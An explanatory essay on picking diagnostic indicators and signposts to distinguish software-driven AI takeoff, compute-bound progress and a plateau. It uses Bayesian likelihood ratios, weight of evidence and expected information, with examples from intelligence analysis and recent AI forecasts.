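# Choosing AI indicators that discriminate between rival scenarios

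## What makes an indicator discriminating rather than confirming?

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence helps to tell rival explanations apart. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) illustrates the idea with a patient's temperature. A high reading, however accurate, is good evidence that the patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness he has, because so many illnesses cause a fever. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer adds that intelligence analysts commonly find that most of the evidence for the explanation they favour also fits the other explanations.

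Scores on standard tests are rising, spending on data centres is growing, and AI systems are taking over more of the programming at the companies that build them. These trends show that artificial intelligence is advancing, but several very different futures begin with them, so they can't be used to determine which one has begun.

### Indicators and signposts

A scenario here is a description of how AI might develop that is specific enough to make some observations more probable than others. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that people track because it may be evidence of which scenario is under way.

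Intelligence trainers often ask for more than that. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), teaching slides from a US firm that trains analysts, gives a loose definition (observable phenomena that help to track events and warn of change) and a strict one, a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing in question were happening. One of its examples is a drug laboratory. Exhaust fans running in cold weather, blacked-out windows, high electricity bills and bulk purchases of acetone each have innocent explanations, but a house with all of them is much harder to explain innocently. According to the slides, an indicator should also be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique, and the fever lacks the last of these qualities.

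A signpost is a stated reading of an indicator, with a threshold and a date, that favours one scenario over at least one rival. For example, the yearly gain of the best AI models on some index of ability is an indicator. A hypothetical signpost would be a gain of less than two points during 2027, which would favour a stall over continued progress. Without the threshold and the date, two people who disagree can both take the same gain as evidence that they were right.

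### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary is older than Heuer's book. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, described experiments at the University of Michigan for the US Air Force on what he called diagnostic information processing. In his preferred design, people judged how strongly each item of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer combined the judgments. He preferred this design because his subjects were conservative, meaning that when they combined the evidence themselves, they changed their opinions less than their own reading of it warranted.

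The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence drew on this kind of research for a trial in the summer of 1967, which the analyst Jack Zlotnick reported in the agency's journal. He defined "diagnosticity" in a later article, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. Evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely to appear under one hypothesis than another. For example, if foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border before a war as when no war is coming, their deployment is diagnostic.

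### Predicted by one scenario, or only by one

Zlotnick's cases from the Cold War show how easily an analyst can misjudge a reading by testing it against only one hypothesis. The 1967 trial described in Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That spring and summer, there were signs of friction between Havana and Moscow. The Cuban party ousted a veteran communist, and Raúl Castro left Moscow without the usual farewell. Such friction was unlikely if the Soviet Union was about to entrust Cuba with strategic missiles, and an analyst who considered only that hypothesis might have counted it as a serious objection. But friction was hardly more likely if Moscow was planning any other sharp increase in military aid, so the evidence had only slight diagnostic value in the simulated appraisal.

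Zlotnick's other case concerns a great power that moves troops towards the border of a small neighbour. The movement is strong evidence of invasion if the only alternative is that nothing will happen. By the time the troops move, however, weeks of threats and military alerts have usually ruled that alternative out. The remaining alternative is heavy pressure that stops short of invasion, and the troops would move in that case too. Zlotnick remarks that experienced analysts know that evidence which looks telling in retrospect was ambiguous when it arrived. How diagnostic a reading is therefore depends on which hypotheses are being compared, and a reading can stop being diagnostic when those hypotheses change.

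*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Someone who expects automated research to make progress accelerate out of control would have predicted such a rise. So would someone who thinks hardware supply limits progress, since on that view AI may do any amount of the programming without making chips more plentiful. Someone who expects progress to stall soon can also accept the figure, because tools good enough to write most code may arrive before the stall. The rise therefore confirms the first view without counting against the other two.

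Suppose a company's methods improved at an accelerating rate for two years while its stock of hardware hardly grew. People who believe in runaway acceleration would expect this. It would be evidence against the view that hardware sets the pace, and it would contradict a stall. Few real readings separate the scenarios this clearly. Most useful ones are just more probable under one scenario than under another, and analysts express the difference as a likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second.

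### Three futures

The three views in that example correspond to three scenarios, each with a different cause behind the pace of progress.

**Software-driven takeoff** is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better algorithms and automated research, without growth in computing hardware. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that add to it further. This loop suits software because a company can use an improved system almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. In this scenario, each doubling of efficiency should take less time than the last while the stock of hardware stays roughly level. On their central estimates, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take some five weeks about a year and a half after full automation, if no other bottleneck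 appeared. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

**Compute-bound progress** is continued improvement at a pace that depends on the growth of computing hardware, however much of the research AI systems do. Researchers must test their ideas on machines, so a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of machines would spend most of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues treat this scenario as an open possibility. The limited data suggest that a software-driven takeoff cannot happen if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Under this scenario, a developer's progress should slow when its hardware growth slows, even while its automated workforce keeps expanding.

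A **plateau** is a lasting slowdown in frontier capability growth to a small fraction of its earlier rate, despite continued investment of money, hardware and research effort. It would happen because good ideas become harder to find faster than extra effort can make up for, or because some other input, such as training data, runs short. There is some evidence for both. Fields such as agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI. They list these as frictions that a takeoff would have to overcome, and do not forecast a plateau. The frictions would have to be stronger for a plateau than for compute-bound progress, since they must cancel most of the effect of continued investment.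 In a plateau, we would likely see a series of larger and more expensive models that barely improve on their predecessors.

### The quantities to watch

"Compute" usually means computing hardware and the work it does, and the three scenarios differ in what it is used for. Training compute is used for the long final runs that produce a new model, which can last three months or more. Experimental compute is used for tests that help researchers find out what to put into those runs. Inference compute is used to run finished models for customers or for the developer's own research.

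The last of these determines how many automated researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems produced about half a million tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that a system of expert ability would need no more compute to run than present ones. Whether those researchers would achieve much depends on how much compute is left for their experiments. Outsiders know little about how companies divide compute between running AI systems and running experiments, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such information.

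Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has quadrupled. Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to produce a model of a given ability, so improving it lets a developer build a more capable model on the same machines. Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run a model, and improving it lets the developer run more copies. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every four and a half months. They also warn that hardware grew quickly over the same period, and that some methods pay off fully only at large scale. Some of the apparent software progress may therefore have depended on the growth of compute, and the first two scenarios differ on this point.

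The two other measures describe what models can do. One is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an AI agent would succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that testers run each model about eight times on each task and have skilled people do the tasks to establish how long they take. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary compilation, METR's corrected figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours as of October 2026, and several newer models had no published horizon. This figure means that the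 model has even odds of completing a task that would take an expert about 12 hours, not that it works alone for 12 hours. The tasks are all software tasks.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near the maximum. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the index avoids this problem by putting nearly 40 benchmarks on one scale. A model earns a high score by doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, so a statistical model estimates capability and difficulty together. Epoch AI calls the score "an abstract number" because it has meaning only when converted back into expected scores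 on particular benchmarks. By Epoch AI's count, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Acting before the outcome is known

Ministers and regulators can't wait until it is clear which of the three scenarios is happening. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during a takeoff would outpace normal policymaking, and that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so preparations have to come before the takeoff. Preparing for the wrong scenario can also do harm. They acknowledge that limits on research could delay its benefits, and that a badly drafted rule might let a government slow every developer except a favoured one.

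Indicators that fit every scenario do harm because they make an official more confident without giving any reason for it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55 to an 85% chance, which leaves a 15 to 45% chance that a decision based on it rests on a false assumption. The official needs to know how likely the alternatives are, and only evidence that discriminates between them can change those probabilities.

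The absence of an indicator needs the same scrutiny as its presence. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer objects that there would have been the same lack of indications if India had planned to test and to hide its preparations. AI developers use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues think that substantial automation of research could happen out of public view. An absence of public signs is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff, unless the observer can say which signs would have been visible from outside.

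Heuer also advises analysts to write down in advance which observations would change their minds. People who have done so find it harder to dismiss such an observation when they see it.

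## How is diagnostic value calculated?

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Updating an opinion with a likelihood ratio takes one multiplication, and the rule follows from counting cases. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper declassified long after his death, explained it with an example about causes of death, using figures he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". He supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in their beds, and that a quarter of men who die of other causes do.

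Out of 60 men, then, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed. The other 48 die of other causes, 12 of them in bed. Before we know anything about a particular man, the odds on heart failure are 12 to 48, or 1 to 4. If we learn that he died in bed, only 20 men are still relevant, and the odds become 8 to 12. Learning this has multiplied the odds by 8/3, which is the likelihood ratio, 2/3 divided by 1/4.

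The same argument works for any two scenarios S and R and any reading E. Write P(E|S) for the probability of E if S is true. The probability of S once E has occurred is P(S) × P(E|S) / P(E), and the same formula holds for R. When we divide one by the other, P(E) cancels:

P(S|E) / P(R|E) = P(S) / P(R) × P(E|S) / P(E|R)

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio, where "prior" and "posterior" mean before and after the reading. Zlotnick's analysts at the CIA used this form of Bayes' theorem.

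### Absent readings

If the man did not die in bed, the odds of heart failure fall from 1:4 to 1:9, because 4 of the 40 men who died elsewhere had heart failure and 36 did not. The absence of the reading has its own likelihood ratio, 1/3 divided by 3/4, or 4/9. It has to be calculated separately, because inverting the ratio for the reading's presence would give 3/8.

Such pairs of ratios can be checked, because the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, credits him with this discovery. Good illustrates it in *Weight of Evidence* with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1.

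If an observer doubles the odds that a die is loaded after every six but leaves them unchanged after any other throw, the average multiplier for a fair die becomes 7/6. After enough throws, this observer will be sure that any die is loaded. People make the same mistake when they revise their views each time an AI milestone arrives but never when an expected one fails to arrive.

### Weight of evidence

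Multiplying many ratios is awkward, so Turing and Good worked with logarithms. Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To derive this definition, he requires that the weight depend only on the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and that the weight and the prior probability together determine the posterior probability. These requirements imply that the weight rises with the likelihood ratio. He also wants weights to add up, which only the logarithm achieves. The rule then becomes that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds.

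The probabilities of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add. A positive weight favours the scenario, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero changes nothing.

Turing measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the name to Banbury, the town where the codebreakers had their scoring sheets printed. He thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive.

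Turing extended his example to three facts about the dead man. Dying in bed scores 4.3 decibans for heart failure, having a father who died of it scores 3.8, and having a bedroom on the ground floor scores 10, for a total of 18.1. The prior odds of 1 to 4 equal minus 6 decibans, and adding these gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Turing stated that this sum assumes the three facts are independent of one another, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who die of other causes.

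### One example in full

The same arithmetic applies to the three AI futures. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative, not estimated from data. Before any indicator is read, software-driven takeoff has a probability of 0.3, compute-bound progress 0.5 and a plateau 0.2.

Indicator A is whether the best AI systems score close to the maximum on a hard benchmark within a year. Indicator B is whether algorithmic efficiency starts improving faster while experimental compute stays flat.

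| | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "yes" on A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chance of "yes" on B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After "yes" on A | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| After "no" on A | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| After "yes" on B | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| After "no" on B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Multiplying each scenario's prior by the chance of a "yes" on A under that scenario gives 0.285, 0.450 and 0.140. These add up to 0.875, the overall chance of a "yes". Dividing each product by 0.875 gives the scenarios' probabilities after a "yes", which are 0.33, 0.51 and 0.16. The calculation for a "no" is the same but uses the chances of "no" (0.05, 0.10 and 0.30).

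A "yes" on A would make headlines but hardly change the scenarios' probabilities. Its likelihood ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. That is 0.2 decibans, which is less than a person can notice, by Good's estimate. A "no" is much more informative because it more than doubles the probability of a plateau, but the chance of getting one is only one in eight.

A "yes" on B favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by 6 to 1 (7.8 decibans) and over a plateau by 12 to 1 (10.8 decibans). A "no" only roughly halves the probability of takeoff, because takeoff had a 40% chance of producing a "no". B also does little to separate compute-bound progress from a plateau, with a ratio of 2 for a "yes" and close to 1 for a "no".

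### What an indicator promises in advance

Someone choosing which indicators to track doesn't yet know what the readings will be, and so needs to average each indicator's diagnostic value over the possible readings. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed such an average for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. He based it on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Entropy in bits is calculated by multiplying each scenario's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. It is zero when one scenario is certain, and 1.585 bits when three scenarios are equally likely.

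Expected information is the entropy before the reading minus the average entropy after it. The priors in the example have an entropy of 1.485 bits. A "yes" on B, which has a 24% chance, would leave 0.974 bits, and a "no" would leave 1.368. The weighted average is 1.273, so B's expected information is about 0.21 bits. For A, the two results would leave 1.444 and 1.404 bits, with a weighted average of 1.439, so its expected information is about 0.05 bits. On these numbers, B would provide more than four times as much information as A on average.

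Statisticians also call this quantity mutual information, because it is the same in both directions. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out that it equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the reading from learning which scenario is true. An indicator therefore can't help anyone identify the true scenario if knowing the scenario wouldn't help them predict the indicator. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that if a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true scenario, the expected information is exactly how much she should expect her score to improve from seeing the reading.

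A reading with a very high likelihood ratio can still be worth little in advance if it is rare. For example, an event might have a 1% chance of happening under takeoff and a 0.01% chance under either of the other scenarios. Its likelihood ratio is 100, and seeing it would raise the probability of takeoff from 0.30 to about 0.98. But it has only a 0.3% chance of happening, and its absence would barely change the probabilities. Its expected information is about 0.005 bits, a tenth of the benchmark's.

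Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, recorded the sex and appearance of about 500 passers-by on a university campus in California. None of the men wore a skirt and none of the women had a beard, so seeing either one settled a person's sex and had an infinite likelihood ratio. But few people had either, so asking about a skirt would let someone guess a passer-by's sex correctly only 52% of the time, and asking about a beard 59%, compared with 93% for hair length. Nelson was criticising the practice of ranking questions by their average likelihood ratio, under which a question has infinite value if it has any chance, however small, of giving a certain answer. He also had 148 students rank four questions by usefulness. Exactly the order implied by expected information was given by 32% of them, and none gave the order implied by the average ratio.

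Besides expected information, Nelson's comparison includes another reasonable measure, the improvement in the chance of guessing correctly. In the example, the best guess before any reading is compute-bound progress, which has a 50% chance of being right. Knowing A would raise that chance to 51%, and knowing B would raise it to 63%, so B scores higher on both measures.

An average also doesn't show how much a single reading can mislead. Turing calculated the expected weight of evidence in advance to judge one of his codebreaking procedures, about fifteen years before Lindley's paper. According to Good, Turing also found that if the weight follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its mean. Evidence that favors the true hypothesis by 9 decibans on average (a factor of about 8 in the odds) would therefore point the wrong way about 15% of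 the time.

### Measurement error

Measurement errors pull the likelihood ratio towards 1. Outsiders can't observe a company's experimental compute directly, so suppose they estimate B and are right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Under takeoff, the chance of a reported "yes" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.26 under compute-bound progress and 0.23 under a plateau. The likelihood ratio of takeoff to compute-bound progress falls from 6 to 2.2, and the expected information falls from 0.21 to 0.06 bits, barely more than the benchmark's.

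When the event is rare, false alarms account for most of the loss in an indicator's diagnostic value. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, use the term "leak" for the chance that a medical finding appears without the disease. Their formula implies that a finding's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the leak. If false alarms alone produce a "yes" 20% of the time, a "yes" can multiply the odds of takeoff by at most 5, even if takeoff would be certain to produce one.

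Analysts should estimate the error rate before the report arrives because, as Zlotnick warned, their existing beliefs affect how accurate they think a report is. In 1962, Cuban refugees claimed to have seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought that Moscow would never do anything so foolish would also have doubted the refugees, so evidence that could have changed the analyst's mind would have had no effect.

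Zlotnick also noted that evidence about a changing situation loses value with age. That summer, the Soviet Union gave public assurances that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but such assurances do not bind a government forever. Similarly, a two-year-old measurement of algorithmic efficiency is weaker evidence than a recent one about whether a takeoff is under way now, because the research process may have changed since.

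### Badly placed thresholds

A good quantity can make a poor signpost if its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly gain on a capability index averages 24 points under takeoff and 14 under compute-bound progress, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both.

- **A gain of more than 4 points** is almost certain under takeoff and has a 98% chance under compute-bound progress, so a "yes" has a ratio of 1.02.
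- **A gain of more than 19 points** has an 84% chance under takeoff and a 16% chance under compute-bound progress. A "yes" multiplies the odds on takeoff by about 5, and a "no" divides them by about 5.
- **A gain of more than 34 points** would be overwhelming evidence of takeoff, with a ratio of about 700. But even takeoff would produce one only 2% of the time, and a "no" would have a ratio of 0.98.

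If the two scenarios are equally likely beforehand, the expected information gain is 0.37 bits for the middle threshold and about 0.01 bits for each of the others. Indicator A's threshold is too easy, because the benchmark will probably be saturated within a year under all three scenarios. The chances of saturation within two months might differ much more between scenarios.

### Counting the same evidence twice

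Suppose two research groups both report a "yes" on B. If their reports were independent under every scenario, we could apply the ratios twice, and the probability of takeoff would rise from 0.30 to 0.75 and then to 0.95. But if both groups used the same data and method, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.75. Counting the second report anyway would make the chance of being wrong about takeoff appear to be one in twenty when it is one in four.

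Most cases lie in between. The correct procedure is to estimate, for each scenario, how probable the second report is given the first. If a second "yes" would follow the first 90% of the time under takeoff and 60% of the time otherwise, its ratio is 1.5 instead of 6 or 12, and the probability of takeoff rises to 0.82. Weights of evidence can still be added if the second weight takes the first report into account.

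This matters for AI because many indicators measure the same thing. METR's time horizon and the ECI both measure the same few models, so one strong release raises both.

Zlotnick adds that two items can be independent under one hypothesis and dependent under another. In his experience, analysts dealt with this by splitting a hypothesis into narrower ones, often without knowing the theory. For example, a scenario of compute-bound progress could be split into one version with rapid hardware growth and another with slow growth. Two readings that both depend on hardware would be correlated under the original scenario but might be close to independent within each version.

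### Where the probabilities come from

Turing's letter frequencies came from a count of 1,000 letters of English. No AI takeoff has happened yet, so there is no similar count of how often takeoffs speed up algorithmic efficiency. Some likelihoods can come from running models of AI progress under different assumptions, but many have to come from judgement.

Turing also had to use judgement to set prior probabilities. In one of his examples, three intercepted messages all have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and the question is whether the cipher has a rule that puts them there. He put the prior probability of such a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000 by multiplying three rough estimates: a 1 in 500 chance of a rule fixing two consecutive letters, a 1 in 15 chance that it applied to those positions, and a 1 in 676 chance of that pair of letters. The three messages were so improbable without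 a rule that the odds still came out at about 60 to 1 in favour of one. If his prior had been ten times too high, the odds would still have been about 6 to 1. Turing added that the calculation considered only two possibilities and that there might always be theories nobody had suggested, which is a reason to keep some probability for a catch-all scenario.

Forecasters can break down AI likelihoods in the same way. The 0.60 likelihood of B under takeoff might combine an 80% chance that efficiency speeds up during the period with a 75% chance that outsiders could detect it. People can then argue about each part separately.

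Good also notes that when both probabilities are tiny, as they usually are in court cases, it is easier to judge their ratio directly. He suggests splitting the evidence into pieces, judging the odds both from the pieces and from the whole, and correcting whichever judgement looks wrong when the two disagree. He adds that it may help to imagine the same evidence arriving in a different order.

Some events influence which scenario comes true instead of reflecting it, and Zlotnick found these especially hard to judge. President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against missiles in Cuba were more likely if missiles were coming, so a mechanical calculation would have raised the odds of missiles, even though Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would lower them. Zlotnick's solution was to imagine even odds before the event and estimate what they should be afterwards. Since the prior odds are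 1, the estimate is the likelihood ratio. An AI company's decision to halt training is hard to judge for the same reason, because it may be a sign of rapid progress and also slow it.

### Are the numbers just invented?

Critics inside the CIA objected that no two analysts would agree on the exact figure for an item of evidence, and that people who think in words can't express their beliefs so precisely. Zlotnick reports the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less visibly, and that anyone who has accepted a bet has put a number on a belief. He also accepts that the arithmetic can't correct a mistaken judgement about a single item. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* acknowledges many limitations and describes its study of the Middle East, the most complex of its three, as less satisfying than the others.

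The objection is strongest against a precise posterior. Nobody should believe that the probability of takeoff is 0.75 because an invented 0.60 went into the formula. It is weaker against a ranking of indicators, which often survives large changes in the inputs. Good himself regarded ranges of probability as more fundamental than single values, and we can replace the inputs in the example with ranges:

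| Chance of "yes" | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.02 to 0.08 bits |
| Indicator B | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.42 bits |

A matches B only if every uncertain number is at the end of its range most favorable to A. Someone who accepts the ranges but doesn't trust any particular value within them still has good reason to track B first.

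Some experimental evidence supports this tolerance of rough numbers. Henrion and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities in three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. Even at the mildest setting, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten. The average probability assigned to the correct diagnosis fell surprisingly little, although it dropped sharply for some kinds of input at the most extreme setting.

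The result applies only partly to AI scenarios. One reason for the robustness was that the correct probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, where errors make little difference. With a handful of indicators and three plausible scenarios, the probabilities are far from either extreme. Henrion and colleagues also generated their test patients from the networks themselves, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network had left out a disease or misrepresented how symptoms arise.

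The priors need the same check as the likelihoods. Suppose later evidence nearly rules out takeoff, so its probability is 0.02 and the other two scenarios are at 0.49 each. Indicator B is then expected to provide only 0.03 bits of information, while A is still expected to provide 0.05. A becomes the better choice because the remaining question is whether progress continues or stalls.

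## How precisely must a scenario be stated?

An indicator reading can count for or against a scenario only if the scenario gives that reading a probability. "AI will soon transform science" gives no probability for a ten-point gain on some benchmark by next June. A testable scenario needs an observable quantity, a date, and probabilities for the possible readings on that date.

Those chances must add up to 100%, so a scenario that would fit a small, a medium or a large gain has to divide its probability among them, and it earns less credit for whichever one occurs. Someone who never writes the division down can claim full credit in every case.

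### How a vague scenario absorbs any result

The easiest way to protect a forecast from contrary evidence is to delay its date. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that a takeoff begins in 2027, while another expects one at some time in the next 20 years, with each year equally likely. If no takeoff begins in 2027, the first view loses four fifths of its odds against a rival that expected no takeoff at all. The second loses only a twentieth, and its odds would halve only after ten years without a takeoff. A third person, who moves the date back a year whenever it passes, loses nothing.

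Side assumptions work in a similar way. In the earlier example, takeoff gave a 60% chance of a "yes" on indicator B (faster gains in algorithmic efficiency while experimental compute stays flat), and compute-bound progress gave a 10% chance. A "no" therefore multiplied the odds on takeoff by 0.44. Now suppose new regulation might delay takeoff, and a delay would cut the chance of a "yes" under takeoff to 10%. If believers in takeoff put the chance of a delay at one in three beforehand, a "no" multiplies their odds on takeoff by 0.63. If they mention regulation only after seeing the "no", and then treat the delay as certain, the multiplier is 1 and their odds don't change.

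Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of an AI takeoff that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each is unlikely. For choosing indicators, the solution is to state each scenario's predictions as ranges with probabilities, because a wide range can still differ from a rival scenario's.

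A scenario needs intermediate predictions as well as a precise endpoint. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 around a 6% chance of coming true, but first had to define the term precisely enough that the forecast could be proved wrong. It gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but calls it unfortunate that Anthropic didn't make intermediate predictions that people could have checked along the way.

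Many scenarios written for governments have thresholds but no probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* defines automated AI research as agents that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them. It treats this and eight other parameters as yes-or-no facts and builds its scenarios from combinations of them. These scenarios suit an official who wants to rehearse decisions, but they don't give the probability of a threefold speed-up by any date. A capability that nobody has deployed would also be hard to observe.

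### Newman's slow and fast scenarios

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) asks how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter on AI, defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. He wrote out two scenarios, then looked for indicators in the differences between them.

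In his slow scenario, larger models bring smaller gains than before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, keep improving, but only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Such tasks make up only part of most jobs. If AI makes half of someone's work ten times faster, the other half still takes as long as before, so total output rises to only about 1.8 times its previous level. AI at most doubles the speed of the search for new research ideas. By 2035 it is as familiar as the smartphone but has not caused any radical change.

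In the fast scenario, machines generate good training data, so compute can replace scarce data and talent. AI improves the algorithms, which speeds up the next round of research. Even so, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. This scenario resembles a software-driven takeoff, although it also relies on growing budgets for data centres. The slow scenario lies between compute-bound progress and a plateau.

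| Signpost | Fast scenario | Slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beyond checkable tasks | Training methods extend to questions without clear answers | Gains stay with checkable tasks |
| Open-ended agents | Mixed success in 2025, wide adoption in 2026 | Mostly poor results in 2025, still no "year of the agent" well past 2030 |
| Multi-hour tasks | Agents plan coherently over several hours, with no barrier in sight | Tasks of more than a few hours prove especially difficult |
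| Adoption beyond early users | AI adapts to a job as a new employee would | Uneven, slowed by inertia and regulation |
| Continued scaling | A larger model improves on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | Larger models appear but bring a smaller leap |
| Capital spending | Keeps growing geometrically | May fall back for a time |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | One every few years |

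The table omits FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, which measures how well AI does AI research engineering, because both scenarios predict rising scores on them. Yet when Newman describes his reasoning signpost, he counts superhuman results on FrontierMath as possible support for the fast scenario. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. That score is also consistent with the slow scenario as written, which sets no ceiling on either test.

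### The signposts in late 2026

Multi-hour tasks discriminated best between the scenarios. In early 2025, a commenter under Newman's post judged that the best public models matched professional programmers on tasks of about an hour. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, though on a different set of tasks. In the slow scenario, progress becomes especially hard beyond a few hours, so this favours the fast one. But the evidence is limited, because Newman's signpost also required long tasks without clear answers, and the results of METR's software tasks are comparatively easy to check.

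The signpost for open-ended agents could hardly have separated the scenarios in 2025, because the forecast was mixed results in one and mostly poor results in the other. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged that agents which operate a computer for their user struggled to find widespread use that year, while coding agents took off. The forecasts differ more for 2026. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. A person had to deal with one of the agent's two errors. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These results favour the fast scenario only modestly, because a single app and a survey of large firms don't establish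 that agents can work unsupervised across the economy.

Adoption beyond early users barely discriminated between the scenarios. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which seems to fit the slow scenario. But Newman had said that regulation, inertia and entrenched interests would not necessarily count against the fast scenario, as long as they didn't obstruct the development of AI itself. The exemption is reasonable, but it means slow adoption can hardly count against the fast scenario.

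Continued scaling failed as a signpost for a different reason. AI Futures Project estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company carried out a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February. Under Newman's signpost, this counts against the fast scenario, but his description of that scenario has capabilities rising while model size stays constant or even shrinks. Because the signpost conflicts with the description, we can't say which scenario the estimate supports.

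*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous year's. The slow scenario allowed for a pullback but gave no date for it, so one more year of growth is weak evidence against that scenario. We would also expect this growth if progress were limited by compute.

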